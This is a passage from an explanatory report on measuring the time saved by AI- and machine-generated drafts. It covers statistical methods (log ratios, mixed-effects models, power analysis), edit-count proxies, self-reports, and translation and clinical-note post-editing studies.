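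*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tests whether missing times could have changed its result. In this METR experiment, sixteen developers completed 246 coding tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection, and took 19% longer on the tasks where it was allowed. For 27 tasks, nobody had reviewed the code by the end of the study, so the time spent on corrections after review was missing. The researchers filled each gap with the average for its condition, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. They then tried an hour for one condition and zero for the other, and vice versa. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other, so the missing times couldn't have reversed the result.

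### The fixed order and the mental load

Every doctor wrote before editing, so practice may have made the editing look faster. Moramarco and colleagues point out that this order could also have slowed the editing, since a doctor who has settled on one way of telling the story may be slower to accept a different one.

The table doesn't show which effect was larger, but model A's overall saving would disappear only if the drafts would have taken 58% longer to edit had the doctors not written a note first. For Dr B, 6% longer would be enough. The comparison between drafts is more reliable, because the doctors edited all three after writing and in random order. Writing first also made it easy to abandon a bad draft, since the doctor had a finished note ready to paste, whereas in a clinic they would have had to write one.

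Moramarco and colleagues planned to vary the order in later work, but in their follow-up, *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), the doctors still made their own notes first and kept them on the screen while editing. Five doctors each edited five notes for each of 57 mock consultations, 1,425 edits in all. Human-written notes took an average of 96.5 seconds to edit and generated ones 136.4. The eight complete rows of the earlier study give 104 and 138 seconds, which is surprisingly close for so small a sample. But the follow-up compares drafts with one another, so it doesn't measure the time saved over unaided writing.

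One doctor's worry that editing takes less time but more mental effort is harder to deal with. If it is right, a 62% saving may well be worth the effort, but a 5% saving probably isn't. The study may even have understated the effort, because the doctors had already worked out what the note should contain. Nine short tasks are also unlikely to tire doctors enough to affect their times. An evaluator could test for fatigue by timing a full day's notes in each condition and checking whether editing slows down more than writing towards the end of the day.

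### Why the times are skewed

Writing and editing times usually have a long tail of texts that take very long. Times can't fall below zero, but a note can easily take five times as long as usual. The effects of different causes of delay also tend to multiply. If a difficult case doubles the time and a slow writer doubles it again, the note takes four times as long.

*Analyzing lognormal data* (Motulsky, Head and Clarke, 2025) explains how multiplication produces this shape. If chance either doubles or halves a value of 10, doubling adds 10 but halving subtracts only 5, so the results spread further upwards than downwards. Taking logarithms removes the imbalance, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Doubling a value adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, and halving it subtracts the same amount. Data whose logarithms follow the symmetrical bell curve are called lognormal.

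Most standard tests work better on such data after this step. Motulsky and colleagues simulated two sets of drug measurements in which the true value in one group was four times that in the other. An ordinary t test, which compares averages, found no clear difference (p = 0.22), and a check for outliers flagged the largest value in each group. On the logarithms, the t test estimated a ratio of 2.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 6.9 (p = 0.015), and the check found no outliers. In a timing study, a text that took a long time to edit may likewise look like an error on the original scale but be ordinary on the logarithmic one.

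For paired times, such as those the same doctor takes to write and to edit one note, Motulsky and colleagues recommend a t test on the logarithms of the ratios. Model A's eight log ratios average −0.605, and e^−0.605 = 0.546, which is the geometric mean again.

A saving calculated from logarithms is therefore not necessarily the same as the saving in hours. Becker and colleagues, who also analysed the logarithms of their times, explain that the two are equal only if the random scatter around the predicted time is the same in both conditions. Their simple ratio of average times gave a similar slowdown to the logarithmic model. The consultation-note study does not meet this requirement. The doctors' writing times range from 2:14 to 4:21, a factor of about two, while their editing times for model A range from 0:38 to 4:30, a factor of seven. This is why the geometric mean gives a saving of 45%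 and the totals give 37%. An evaluator can use logarithms to test for an effect and still report the totals to whoever is paying.

### Repeated times from the same people

The eight ratios come from three doctors, so they don't meet the t test's assumption of independence. All of Dr B's ratios for model A are higher than any of the other two doctors', so a fourth note from Dr B would mostly have given the researchers more information about Dr B.

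Treating the eight log ratios as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for model A's saving of 9% to 67%. Averaging the log ratios for each doctor first, which leaves three numbers to analyse, gives an interval from a saving of 84% to an increase of 81%. The first interval indicates that the drafts save time, but the second is the better guide to what other doctors would gain, and it is too wide to show whether the drafts save time or add to it.

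Averaging by writer is safe but wasteful, and it ignores the fact that the writers worked on the same texts. A mixed-effects model deals with both kinds of repetition at once. In a simple version, the time that writer i takes on text j is

log tᵢⱼ = a + b·dᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vᵢ·dᵢⱼ + wⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where d is 1 if the writer has a draft and 0 otherwise. The number of interest is b, the average effect of a draft, and the typical saving is 1 − e^b. The term u makes some writers faster than others, v lets a draft help some writers more than others, and w makes some texts harder. Whatever remains goes into e. Statisticians call u and w random intercepts and v a random slope. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial for psychologists, add a random slope for texts too, which here would allow for some texts having better drafts than others.

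"Random" means that the model treats these writers and texts as a sample from a larger population. It estimates how much writers vary in general, and from that, how far b might differ for writers outside the study. Green and colleagues criticise an earlier post-editing study for giving each translator a separate fixed term instead, which limits the conclusions to those translators.

These terms account for much of the variation in real timings. In *QE4PE*, removing translator and segment from the model cut the share of variance it explained from 93% to 41%. *DivEMT* also models the logarithm of time, and its estimates for two of the Dutch translators differ by 0.92, which means one took about two and a half times as long as the other on the same material.

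The random slope for writers is easy to leave out and probably matters most. Green and colleagues included it, and reported that six of their 16 German translators were faster on average without a draft. Läubli and colleagues used only random intercepts, and relied mainly on plain averages because they had so few translators. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* started with random slopes but removed them one at a time whenever the software couldn't fit the model. This is a common compromise, but it tends to make the result look more certain, because a model without the slope for writers assumes that every writer gains equally.

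Doctors differ in which notes take them longest to edit, as well as in overall speed. In the 2022 follow-up, the researchers ranked the notes by each doctor's editing time, which removes differences in speed, and measured how well the rankings agreed. The agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is the usual minimum acceptable value. A statistical model can estimate this variation only if several people edit the same drafts.

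### How many writers and texts

Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator needs to decide how small a saving is worth detecting. The usual target is 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The number of pairs of times needed, one with a draft and one without, depends on how much the log ratios vary. For model A, their standard deviation is 0.606.

A saving of 20% is a ratio of 0.8, whose logarithm is −0.223. The number of pairs is then

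n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.606/0.223)² ≈ 58

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a 10% saving would take about 260 pairs, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

The figure of 58 is only a rough guide, because a standard deviation from eight notes is very uncertain. The values compatible with it would put the number of pairs needed anywhere from about 25 to 240. The doctors also wrote and edited notes of the same consultation. If a study pairs different texts, differences in difficulty will add to the variation, and it will need more pairs.

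These 58 pairs have to be independent, which in practice means 58 writers with one pair each. It is tempting to recruit six writers and give each of them ten pairs. Suppose, though, that a third of the variance in the log ratios comes from lasting differences between writers in how much a draft helps them, and the rest varies from text to text. With k pairs per writer, the number of writers needed is

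58 × (1/3 + 2/(3k))

| Pairs per writer | Writers needed | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 33 | 99 |
| 10 | 24 | 240 |
| No limit | 20 | – |

Extra texts average out the variation between texts, but not the differences between writers. With fewer than 20 writers, no number of texts is enough. Brysbaert and Stevens report the same result from a theoretical analysis by Westfall and colleagues, in which the number of items needed rises rapidly as the number of participants falls, and eventually becomes infinite. The pattern is similar in perception research. According to *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated*, detecting a 10% difference between groups takes 450 people if each responds to one stimulus, 300 with two stimuli and still 205 with 16.

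*DivEMT* fits its model to 7,434 sentence timings, but they come from only three translators for each language. Drafts from Google Translate lowered the log time for Ukrainian by 0.49, a 39% reduction in time, and the effect was highly significant. Arabic translators were faster than Ukrainian ones by the same 0.49, but that difference wasn't significant (p = 0.12). Each translator worked both with and without drafts, so the effect of drafts can be estimated by comparing each person's own times, whereas the comparison between languages is between two groups of three people. Even the result for drafts is probably less certain than it looks, because the model has no random slope for translators.

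The same limit applies to texts. *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects*, a psychology paper, warns that adding participants eventually stops helping if the set of items is small. If a hundred doctors edited drafts of the same three consultations, their timings would give a precise answer about those three but little information about others. A study meant to cover a clinic's work therefore needs many doctors and many consultations.

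Evaluators need somewhat fewer timings if they make the times less noisy. Becker and colleagues asked the developers to forecast how long each task would take without AI, and included the logarithm of that forecast in the model. The forecasts predicted the actual times well, so the model could separate the effect of the task from the effect of using AI. The forecasts couldn't bias the comparison, because the developers made them before random assignment decided which tasks would allow AI. A writer could make a similar forecast for a report or a letter in a few seconds.

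## Substitutes for timing: edit counts, predicted time and writers' own estimates

An evaluator who has only the drafts and the finished texts can count the edits between them, try to predict the editing time from the kinds of edits, or ask the writers whether the drafts made them faster. All three methods are cheaper than a timing study, but none of them measures time, so their value depends on how well their results correlate with actual editing time.

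### Edit distance and HTER

An edit distance can count either characters or words. The best-known character count is Levenshtein distance. Researchers in machine translation more often use HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate, which counts words and allows for the length of the text:

HTER = smallest number of edits / words in the corrected text

Moving a run of words to another place counts as one edit. If a generated note reads "Patient has been coughing since three days and denies fever" and the doctor changes "since" to "for", that is one edit in a ten-word sentence, so the HTER is 0.1.

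If the patient did have a fever, the doctor must also change "denies" to "reports", and the HTER rises to 0.2. The two edits count equally, but anyone fluent in English can fix "since" at a glance. To fix "denies", the doctor has to remember what the patient said or find it in the recording, and the edited text doesn't show that work. A draft that needs no edits has an HTER of zero, however long the doctor takes to check it.

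HTER also doesn't count work that the editor undoes. If a translator deletes a phrase, tries two alternatives and then restores the original, the HTER is still zero. A low HTER can also come from careless editing, since a doctor who overlooks "denies" makes only one edit. Evaluators therefore need to check the quality of the finished texts here too.

Edit counts have practical advantages. Breaks don't affect them, and an evaluator can calculate them years later if someone has kept both versions of each text. They are most attractive when people are already correcting drafts as part of their job.

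### The weather-forecast study

SumTime-Mousam, a program from the SumTime project, turned the output of a numerical weather model into draft forecasts for offshore oil rigs. The company Weathernews used it for about 150 forecasts a day, and its forecasters corrected the drafts before sending them to customers. The SumTime researchers could therefore study the edits without paying anyone to make them. In 2005 they published results from 2,728 forecasts, about a million words, collected in the summer of 2003.

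Weathernews had stored the finished forecasts but not the drafts, so the researchers recreated the drafts by running the program again on the final weather data. They then used software to split both versions into phrases, each describing the weather at one point in time, and to pair the phrases by wind direction, speed and time. A manual check of 100 pairs found one mistake.

| Result | Phrases | Share |
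|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43,914 | 60% |
| Edited | 21,519 | 30% |
| No matching phrase | 7,608 | 10% |

When a phrase had no match, it was usually because the forecaster disagreed with the program about which changes in the weather to mention. On one day, the wind was forecast to drop slightly for a few hours in the afternoon. The program described a gradual fall and then a rise, while the forecaster wrote only that the wind would decrease "for a time". The forecasters knew what rig crews needed to plan their work and left out details that would distract them.

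The edited phrases contained 54,919 changes, of which 46% were deletions, 19% additions and 35% replacements. To estimate the effort involved, the researchers gave each addition or replacement a weight of 5 and each deletion a weight of 1, following earlier work on machine translation. They treated writing a forecast from scratch as adding every word, each with a weight of 5. On this scale, editing took 0.15 times as much effort as writing.

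Nobody measured any times, so the ratio of 0.15 does not show a time saving of 85%. The ratio also depends on the edit weights. If deletions had the same weight as other edits, the weighted total of the changes in the edited phrases would be 58% higher. Assuming the ratio is based on those changes alone, it would rise from 0.15 to about 0.24.

The ratio also leaves out reading time. Each forecast had about 400 words. Suppose a forecaster types 40 words a minute and reads 200. Typing the forecast would take ten minutes, while reading the draft would take two minutes and editing it a minute and a half. The saving would then be 65%, or less if the forecaster stopped to compare the draft with the data.

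Forecasters often generated a draft, noticed a problem with the weather data, corrected the data and generated another draft. The edit count leaves out this work because the researchers recreated the drafts from the final data. It also leaves out a benefit of the first draft, which helped forecasters understand the data.

One forecaster edited 4% of phrases and another edited 93%. They worked on different forecasts, but differences in the weather are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The forecaster who edited the most was one of the most experienced and took pride in writing well. A company that judged the program by only one of these two forecasters' edits would think it either almost perfect or nearly useless.

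The researchers had expected people to change only what was wrong. They found four reasons for edits:

- correcting a fault, such as the program's overuse of "then";
- improving a phrase that was already acceptable;
- following a personal preference, as when three forecasters regularly changed "easing" to "decreasing";
- adjusting the text after another edit, for example by adding a wind direction to one phrase after deleting the phrase before it.

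All four take the editor's time, so an evaluator estimating editing time should count them all. A developer looking for faults to fix needs to separate them, which the researchers couldn't do reliably from the texts alone. They concluded that they should have asked the forecasters to explain their edits. They also recommended a pilot in which everyone edits the same texts, to show which changes are personal habits.

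### Why a few edits can take a long time

Edit counts are an imperfect substitute for timing because making more edits was only weakly linked to taking longer, both at Autodesk and in the translation company's log. In an earlier analysis, Koponen also found that people rated some sentences that needed few edits as hard to correct, and some that needed many as easy.

In *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, Koponen, Aziz and colleagues (2012) investigated which edits are slow. Eight people, six of them professional translators, corrected Spanish translations from eight systems. From each editor's work, the researchers picked four sentences that had taken unusually long per word despite needing few edits. They compared these 32 sentences with 32 others of similar length and HTER that had taken the same editors a short or average time.

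In the sentences that were quicker to edit, editors had more often corrected a word ending, chosen a better synonym or replaced one noun with another. The slower sentences had more untranslated words, mistranslated idioms and words that were the wrong part of speech, such as a noun where a verb was needed, and editors had to move more words over long distances. These errors can obscure a sentence's structure, so the editor may have to work out what the sentence means before deciding what to change.

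Koponen and colleagues found that superfluous words were more common in sentences that were edited quickly, probably because most were small words such as articles, and that wrong punctuation appeared only in those sentences. They had expected otherwise, because the ranking of errors by mental difficulty they began with placed both fairly high.

Koponen and colleagues suggest using post-editing time as a sign of cognitive effort. Their comparison partly supports this, because sentences with equally few edits took longer when the errors looked mentally harder. However, they had no separate measure of mental effort, such as eye movements. Interruptions may also explain some of the long times, which is a particular risk when researchers select the longest ones.

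Editing time also matched a human ranking of the systems more closely than edit counts did. An earlier evaluation had ranked all eight by human judgement. Ordering them by average editing time swapped only two pairs of neighbours, a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means an identical order). The correlation was 0.74 for HTER and 0.67 for keystrokes, though with only eight systems, chance could explain much of the difference. One system's drafts needed more edits per word than another's (0.31 against 0.28) but took less time per sentence (78 seconds against 82).

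All eight editors also corrected the same 20 translations. The third-slowest editor had the second-lowest HTER and pressed fewer keys on average than the two fastest. This editor seems to have planned each correction before typing, and edit counts alone would suggest that they were among the fastest. Two other slow editors made many changes, often rewriting the same passage several times.

Evaluators can improve edit counts by grouping changes that belong together. In Spanish, replacing a noun may mean changing its article and adjective too, so one decision produces three edits. Koponen and colleagues describe a method that counts such a group as one action, but it needs specially annotated training data and is hard to transfer to other languages.

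Lacruz, Shreve and Angelone grouped keystrokes similarly in a case study in the same workshop volume, *Proceedings of WPTP 2012* (O'Brien, Simard and Specia, 2012). They counted a word typed with two pauses in the middle as one editing event. In segments with many events, the translator's average pause was shorter relative to the time spent on each word. They suggest that a cluster of short pauses may indicate mental effort that the total pause time would not show. But they studied one translator and 15 segments, and they used the number of events itself to decide which segments were demanding.

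### Predicting correction time

Vadehra and colleagues used their timings of grammar correction to train PEET (post-editing effort in time), a model that predicts how many seconds a professional editor needs for a sentence. It uses the number and type of edits, the length of the sentence and whether the sentence needed any correction, so it can allow different amounts of time for different kinds of edit.

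Editors took an average of 31.2 seconds to correct an original sentence. They took 26.8 seconds (14% less) when they started from one correction program's version and 27.5 seconds (12% less) when they started from the other's. The finished sentences also agreed slightly better with the official corrections when editors started from a program's version.

PEET's predictions for single sentences are rough. The best correlation with the actual times was 0.565, so the model explained about a third of the variation. Its predictions were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, which is more than half of the editing time for a typical sentence. Most of the remaining variation probably comes from differences between editors and from thinking that doesn't show in the edits.

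If such errors are random, they largely cancel out in an average over 1,000 sentences, leaving an uncertainty of about a second in the mean, which is small enough to detect a saving of four seconds. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every sentence in the same direction. PEET was trained on the output of two older programs, so if a new program's output is so fluent that its mistakes are harder to find, PEET could underestimate the editing time for all of it.

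Rewriting had the strongest link with correction time, followed by punctuation. Vadehra and colleagues also concluded that editors spent considerable time deciding whether a sentence needed correcting at all. The punctuation result seems to conflict with the Spanish study, where punctuation made little difference. This may be because Vadehra and colleagues measured the effect of a typical variation in the number of edits, so a quick but common edit can rank above a slow but rare one.

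To test PEET on other programs, Vadehra and colleagues compared its rankings with several human rankings of quality. On two sets of six programs, programs with shorter predicted times mostly ranked higher, with rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.71. A plain count of edited words correlated at least as strongly, at −0.96 and −0.93. On the other sets, neither measure agreed well with the human rankings. These comparisons don't directly test PEET's accuracy, because the human judges rated quality and nobody timed any editing.

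An evaluator can make a simpler version of PEET by timing a small sample. Suppose editors in the sample spend 0.4 seconds reading and checking each word, plus 6 seconds on each edit. A 500-word report with 20 edits should then take 200 + 120 = 320 seconds. If a new system halves the number of edits, the predicted time falls by only 19%, to 260 seconds, so the edit count alone would overstate the time saved.

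The sample also needs to include some unaided writing. An edit count shows how much work a draft required, but unaided writers have no draft to edit. The evaluator therefore has to get the baseline from another source or assume it, as the SumTime researchers did when they gave every written word a weight of 5.

### Automatic scores and consultation notes

Automatic scores can take even less work to obtain than edit counts, because they can compare a draft with a text somebody has already written for another purpose. The 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues tested 18 types of score against the time doctors took to edit consultation notes. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, counts shared words and phrases. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and BertScore uses a language model to compare meanings.

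The researchers compared each note with several reference texts, including the note by the doctor who held the consultation and the version the editing doctors produced. The table shows rank correlations with editing time. The signs are adjusted so that a higher number always means a better guide to the time.

| Score | Compared with the consulting doctor's note | Compared with the edited note |
|---|---|---|
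| Levenshtein distance | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| BertScore | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The number of sentences in the generated note, which requires no reference to calculate, had a correlation of 0.41 with editing time. When the reference was the consulting doctor's note, only Levenshtein distance, BertScore and METEOR did better, and METEOR only barely. ROUGE did worse, so a developer choosing a system would have predicted editing time better by counting sentences than by using ROUGE.

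Levenshtein distance, a count of character edits, surprisingly did best, even though it counts differences in wording that don't change the meaning. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that it works because, like editing time, it reflects how much work it takes to turn one text into another. Length may also contribute, since Levenshtein distance is a total that tends to rise with the length of the note, whereas many of the other scores are proportions.

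The correlations in the right-hand column are much higher, but a doctor has to edit the note before anyone can calculate them, and the evaluator could have timed that editing instead. These scores are therefore useful mainly when someone has saved the edited notes without recording the times. The best correlation available before editing is 0.55, which is too low to predict the time for a particular note with any confidence.

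The number of errors the doctors listed themselves tracked editing time more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for wrong statements and omissions combined. The correlation was 0.78 for omissions alone and 0.60 for wrong statements alone, perhaps because typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting a false one. But the doctors made these lists after editing the notes, so counting errors took more work than timing the edits would have.

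Automatic scores are no more dependable for translation. *Perception vs Reality* (2014), a study at two media organisations, compared editing times with TER, a score calculated like HTER but with an independent translation as the reference. Texts with worse scores tended to take longer to edit from German into English, with a correlation of 0.79, but less time from English into German, with a correlation of −0.58. Each of these correlations comes from only about ten texts. Across all four language directions in the study, the correlation was 0.25.

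### Asking people whether they were faster

That study mainly aimed to compare the time people took with their impressions of it. Twenty staff at Deutsche Welle and the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision translated some texts for public wikis and corrected machine translations of others. The finished texts had to be good enough to publish. The staff were used to translating but had no training in post-editing.

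Five people in each direction then rated which method they thought was faster, from 1 (post-editing) to 5 (translating from scratch), and said which they preferred.

| Direction | Measured productivity with drafts | Average speed rating | Preferred post-editing | Preferred translating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch to English | +13.6% | 2.25 | 0 | 4 |
| English to German | +3.5% | 4.20 | 1 | 4 |
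| English to Dutch | −7.9% | 4.75 | 0 | 4 |
| German to English | −19.2% | 4.00 | 2 | 2 |

According to the abstract of *Perception vs Reality*, users thought post-editing was slower in all four directions, although it was faster in two. The ratings don't quite support this, because the average rating for Dutch to English, where drafts helped most, leans towards post-editing being faster. Users were wrong about which method was faster only for English to German, where the difference was about two minutes in an hour, which few people would notice without timing themselves.

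The users were worse at judging the size of the difference. The English-to-Dutch group believed most strongly that translation was faster, but drafts slowed the German-to-English group much more. The researchers also converted the measured times to the five-point scale and concluded that the users were biased towards translation. This conversion is rather harsh because it reserves a 1 for drafts that halve the time and a 5 for drafts that double it, so a user who was certain about a small difference would count as biased.

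The users' preferences had little to do with speed. Nobody preferred post-editing from Dutch into English, even though it was faster and the users thought so too. They rated it as slightly more effort. Post-editing had the most support from German into English, where it was slowest. An employer would want to know these preferences before introducing the drafts, and timings alone wouldn't have shown them.

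People can also make the opposite mistake and think AI saves them time when it doesn't. Before starting the 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, software developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even after the trial, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

Programming with AI involves much more than correcting a draft, so the size of this error may not apply to writing. But even experienced people can misjudge how a tool affects work they know well. The developers forecast the length of tasks well but were poor at estimating how much the tool changed it, perhaps because nobody did the same task both with and without the tool.

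People may overestimate the speed of the method they like, which would explain the opposite errors in the two studies. Most of the media staff preferred translating, and many developers enjoy using AI. Neither study tested this explanation, and it doesn't fully explain why the 1966 translators offered excessive discounts for post-editing, since some of them found post-editing harder.

Writers' impressions of individual texts may be more reliable than their overall verdict on a tool. Koponen and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which people were more likely to rate a sentence as needing little effort if they had corrected it quickly. If an evaluator can't time writers, it is probably better to ask them how long each text took, right after they finish it, than to ask how much time the drafts saved. To estimate the time saved, writers have to imagine how long the same text would have taken without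 a draft, rather than recall work they have just done.

Self-reports are becoming harder to avoid as more people refuse to work without AI. Some developers in METR's follow-up experiment reported very large gains, but such claims are hard to check because participants held back some tasks. METR still distrusts self-reported gains but plans to try carefully worded questionnaires alongside studies of how developers spend their time.

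It can be hard to tell how long a task took when someone works on several at once. Some developers in the follow-up started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else until it finished, and they found it hard to say how much time to count toward each. Someone who requests three reports at once and edits each one as it arrives would have the same problem.

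## Results in translation

Translation companies rely less on self-reports than most employers, because their software often records working time. Terribile analysed such records from TranslateMedia, covering 90 million words, 879 linguists and 11 language pairs. Between January 2019 and June 2021, the company's freelancers translated about 66 million words without a machine draft and post-edited about 24 million. They had a translation memory in both cases, and a second linguist revised every text. The machine drafts came from a neural translation system that learned from the editors' corrections.

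Post-editing was 66% faster on average, measured in words per hour. Results for single language pairs ranged from 130% faster (English to French) to 7% slower (English to Swedish). The 66% is a throughput gain, equivalent to about 40% less time (1 − 1/1.66), although the paper also calls the 66% a time saving.

The conversion is only approximate, because the 66% compares average speeds. Terribile also reports the speeds of the middle half of jobs, which a few extreme values can't distort:

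| Language pair | Unaided (words per hour) | Post-editing (words per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 320–680 | 800–1,610 |
| English to German | 310–750 | 480–1,310 |
| English to Portuguese | 330–710 | 390–750 |
| English to Polish | 270–870 | 290–860 |
| English to Swedish | 780–2,080 | 550–2,070 |
| All 11 pairs | 330–820 | 530–1,440 |

At the slow end of the range for all pairs, translating 1,000 words takes 3.0 hours unaided and 1.9 hours with a draft, a saving of 38%. At the fast end, it takes 1.2 hours unaided and 0.7 with a draft, a saving of 43%. A saving of 40% therefore describes the typical job fairly well.

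The effect of post-editing varied by language. In French, the whole range of post-editing speeds was above the range of unaided speeds. In Swedish, unaided translators worked at more than twice the usual speed, and generated drafts didn't make them any faster.

Post-editing looks more variable than unaided translation in words per hour, but less variable in hours per 1,000 words. The middle half of post-editing jobs spans 910 words per hour, compared with 490 for unaided jobs. In hours per 1,000 words, the span is 1.2 for post-editing and 1.8 for unaided translation. A manager who needs to predict when a text will be ready should use hours per 1,000 words, and by that measure post-editing is more predictable.

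### From a gain to a loss in Polish

Drafts made English-to-Polish translation 18% faster on average, but 4% slower when outliers are excluded. Terribile identified outliers with a standard rule, which takes the range from slowest to fastest in the middle half of jobs and flags any job that falls outside that range by more than 1.5 times its width.

For Polish post-editing, the upper limit is about 1,700 words per hour. The lower limit is below zero, so the rule can only remove fast jobs. It removed 11% of the post-editing jobs, and these averaged 2,522 words per hour. The remaining post-editing jobs averaged 520 words per hour, compared with 544 for unaided jobs filtered by the same rule.

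At least one of the removed speeds was almost certainly wrong. One editor was recorded at 9,721 words per hour while changing about a fifth of the text, but a very fast reader would reach only about 9,900 just reading the source and the draft. Other outliers, such as 1,709 and 2,378 words per hour, are believable, and 1,709 would have been ordinary in Danish. Terribile looked for explanations in the translation memories, edit counts and client briefs, but found no clear answer.

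The paper concludes that post-editing reduced speed in 89% of the Polish tasks, but the data show only that the average speed of those tasks was below the unaided average. Many of them were faster than that average, since a quarter of all Polish post-editing jobs ran at 860 words per hour or more.

Dividing total words by total hours would make the result less sensitive to the outliers. A false speed of 9,721 words per hour raises an average of speeds considerably, but it has little effect on total hours, because a 1,000-word job would count as six minutes instead of perhaps two hours. The middle halves of the two groups are almost identical, so drafts probably made little difference to the typical Polish job.

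### Were the post-edited texts easier?

TranslateMedia's managers chose between post-editing and unaided translation for each project, based partly on how well machine translation worked for that language and subject. An earlier publication on the company describes the texts it sent to post-editing as well structured and often repetitive. Marketing texts made up 86% of the post-edited work and 63% of the unaided work, while technical marketing texts made up 12% and 22% respectively.

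The linguists also differed between the two kinds of work. Of the 879, 665 did only unaided jobs, 17 did only post-editing and 197 did both. If the company gave post-editing to its quicker freelancers, their speed would look like an effect of the drafts. Comparing the two kinds of work only among the 197 who did both would remove that problem, but the texts would still differ.

The revision times suggest that the difference between the texts matters. Revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on those translated unaided, even though the company set the same standard and paid the same for both. Terribile suggests that revisers may have taken post-edited texts less seriously, that the texts may have been better, or that they may have been easier from the start.

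If the last explanation accounts for the whole difference, and easier texts speed up translators as much as revisers, then the drafts themselves made translators only about 20% faster (1.66/1.38), a time saving of 17%. This rough calculation rests on an untested assumption, but it shows how much of the 40% could come from the choice of texts.

The log can also be used to check the practice of setting pay by edit distance. The correlation between editing speed and the share of the machine draft that editors changed was −0.37, on a scale where −1 means that more edits always go with slower work. Of two jobs picked at random, the one with more edits would be slower about 68% of the time. Including corrections to translation-memory matches weakens the correlation to −0.19 and lowers that figure to about 60%. An editor paid by edit distance would often earn less for a slow job than for a quick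 one.

### Six languages and two systems

Experiments can avoid the problem of managers choosing the texts. In the *DivEMT* experiment, 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages, worked on the same 112 short English documents from sites such as Wikinews. For each language, one translator translated a document unaided, another corrected a draft from Google Translate, and the third corrected a draft from mBART-50, a freely available model. The translators switched roles from document to document and had no translation memory.

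| Language | Unaided speed (words per minute) | Median time saving, Google | Median time saving, mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 54% | 38% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 49% | 49% |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 46% | 9% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 42% | 12% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25% | 11% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 24% | 19% |

The paper reports median throughput gains, converted here to time savings. A median, unlike an average, can be converted directly because the conversion doesn't change the order of the results.

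Post-editing was faster in every language with both systems, but the savings ranged from 9% to 54%. mBART-50 provides the fairer comparison between languages because it was trained on a roughly similar number of example translations for each of the six, while Google's training data for each language is unknown. mBART-50 saved the most time in Italian and Dutch, which are related to English and have fairly simple word forms. Ukrainian is also related to English, but its words change form much more, and the saving was only 12%. Turkish and Arabic are unrelated to English and also have complex word forms.

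This pattern is plausible, but it doesn't explain why mBART-50 saved less time in Dutch than in Italian, even though Dutch is closer to English. The small size of the translator groups may also have affected the results. The Turkish translators worked about twice as fast unaided as the Italian ones, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify, so they had less time to save by using a draft.

The share of Google's sentences that editors accepted unchanged also varied. It was about 25% in Dutch and Italian, but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. The researchers didn't assess the finished translations, so some of the accepted sentences may have needed more work, and part of the saving may have come from lower quality.

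### Two translators per language at a Swiss bank

Läubli and colleagues compared post-editing with a stronger baseline, in which a bank's translators had their translation memory, terminology database and online dictionaries. The translators kept these tools when post-editing, and machine translation filled in only the sentences for which the memory had no close match. Throughput rose from 585 to 934 words per hour in French (60%) and from 453 to 495 in Italian (9%, not statistically significant), equivalent to time savings of 37% and 8%.

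Läubli and colleagues point out that the French system had learned from about 385,000 segments of banking text and the Italian one from about 187,000. The results for each translator suggest another explanation:

| Translator | Without machine translation (words per hour) | With machine translation (words per hour) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First French | 576 | 756 | +31% |
| First Italian | 394 | 521 | +32% |
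| Second French | 594 | 1,112 | +87% |
| Second Italian | 511 | 469 | −8% |

The first French and first Italian translators worked on the same texts in the same order and gained almost exactly the same amount. The whole difference between the languages comes from the other two translators, who also worked in the same order as each other. The Italian translator in this second pair produced work of above-average quality. If the bank had employed someone less particular about style, the Italian result might have been much closer to the French one.

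University lecturers rated the translations without knowing how the translators had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 6, the French texts averaged 4.5 both with and without machine translation, and the Italian texts averaged 4.88 with it and 4.75 without. Ratings for how well the sentences connected were slightly lower with machine translation in both languages, possibly because the system translated each sentence separately.

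Tools have affected results since the early experiments. In a study by Krings that Läubli and colleagues cite, post-editing took 7% less time than translation when people worked with pen and paper, but 20% more on a computer.

### Large gains into Hindi

*Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* reports the largest average saving. Ten professionals translated 200 sentences from news articles over five days, alternating between translating from scratch and post-editing. Post-editing raised throughput from 359 to 979 words per hour, a 63% reduction in time per word.

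The gain was large partly because the baseline was slow. The translators had no translation memory and saw only one sentence at a time, and their unaided speed was well below the bank's 585 words per hour in French. But the slow baseline can't be the only reason, because individual gains ranged from −7% to 411%.

The gains depended strongly on how many sentences each translator accepted unchanged. Four translators accepted between 0% and 3% of the drafts, and their gains ranged from −7% to 105%. The other five accepted between 16% and 25% and gained between 169% and 411%. Everyone received drafts from the same system, so the difference probably reflects how the translators judged the drafts more than how good the drafts were.

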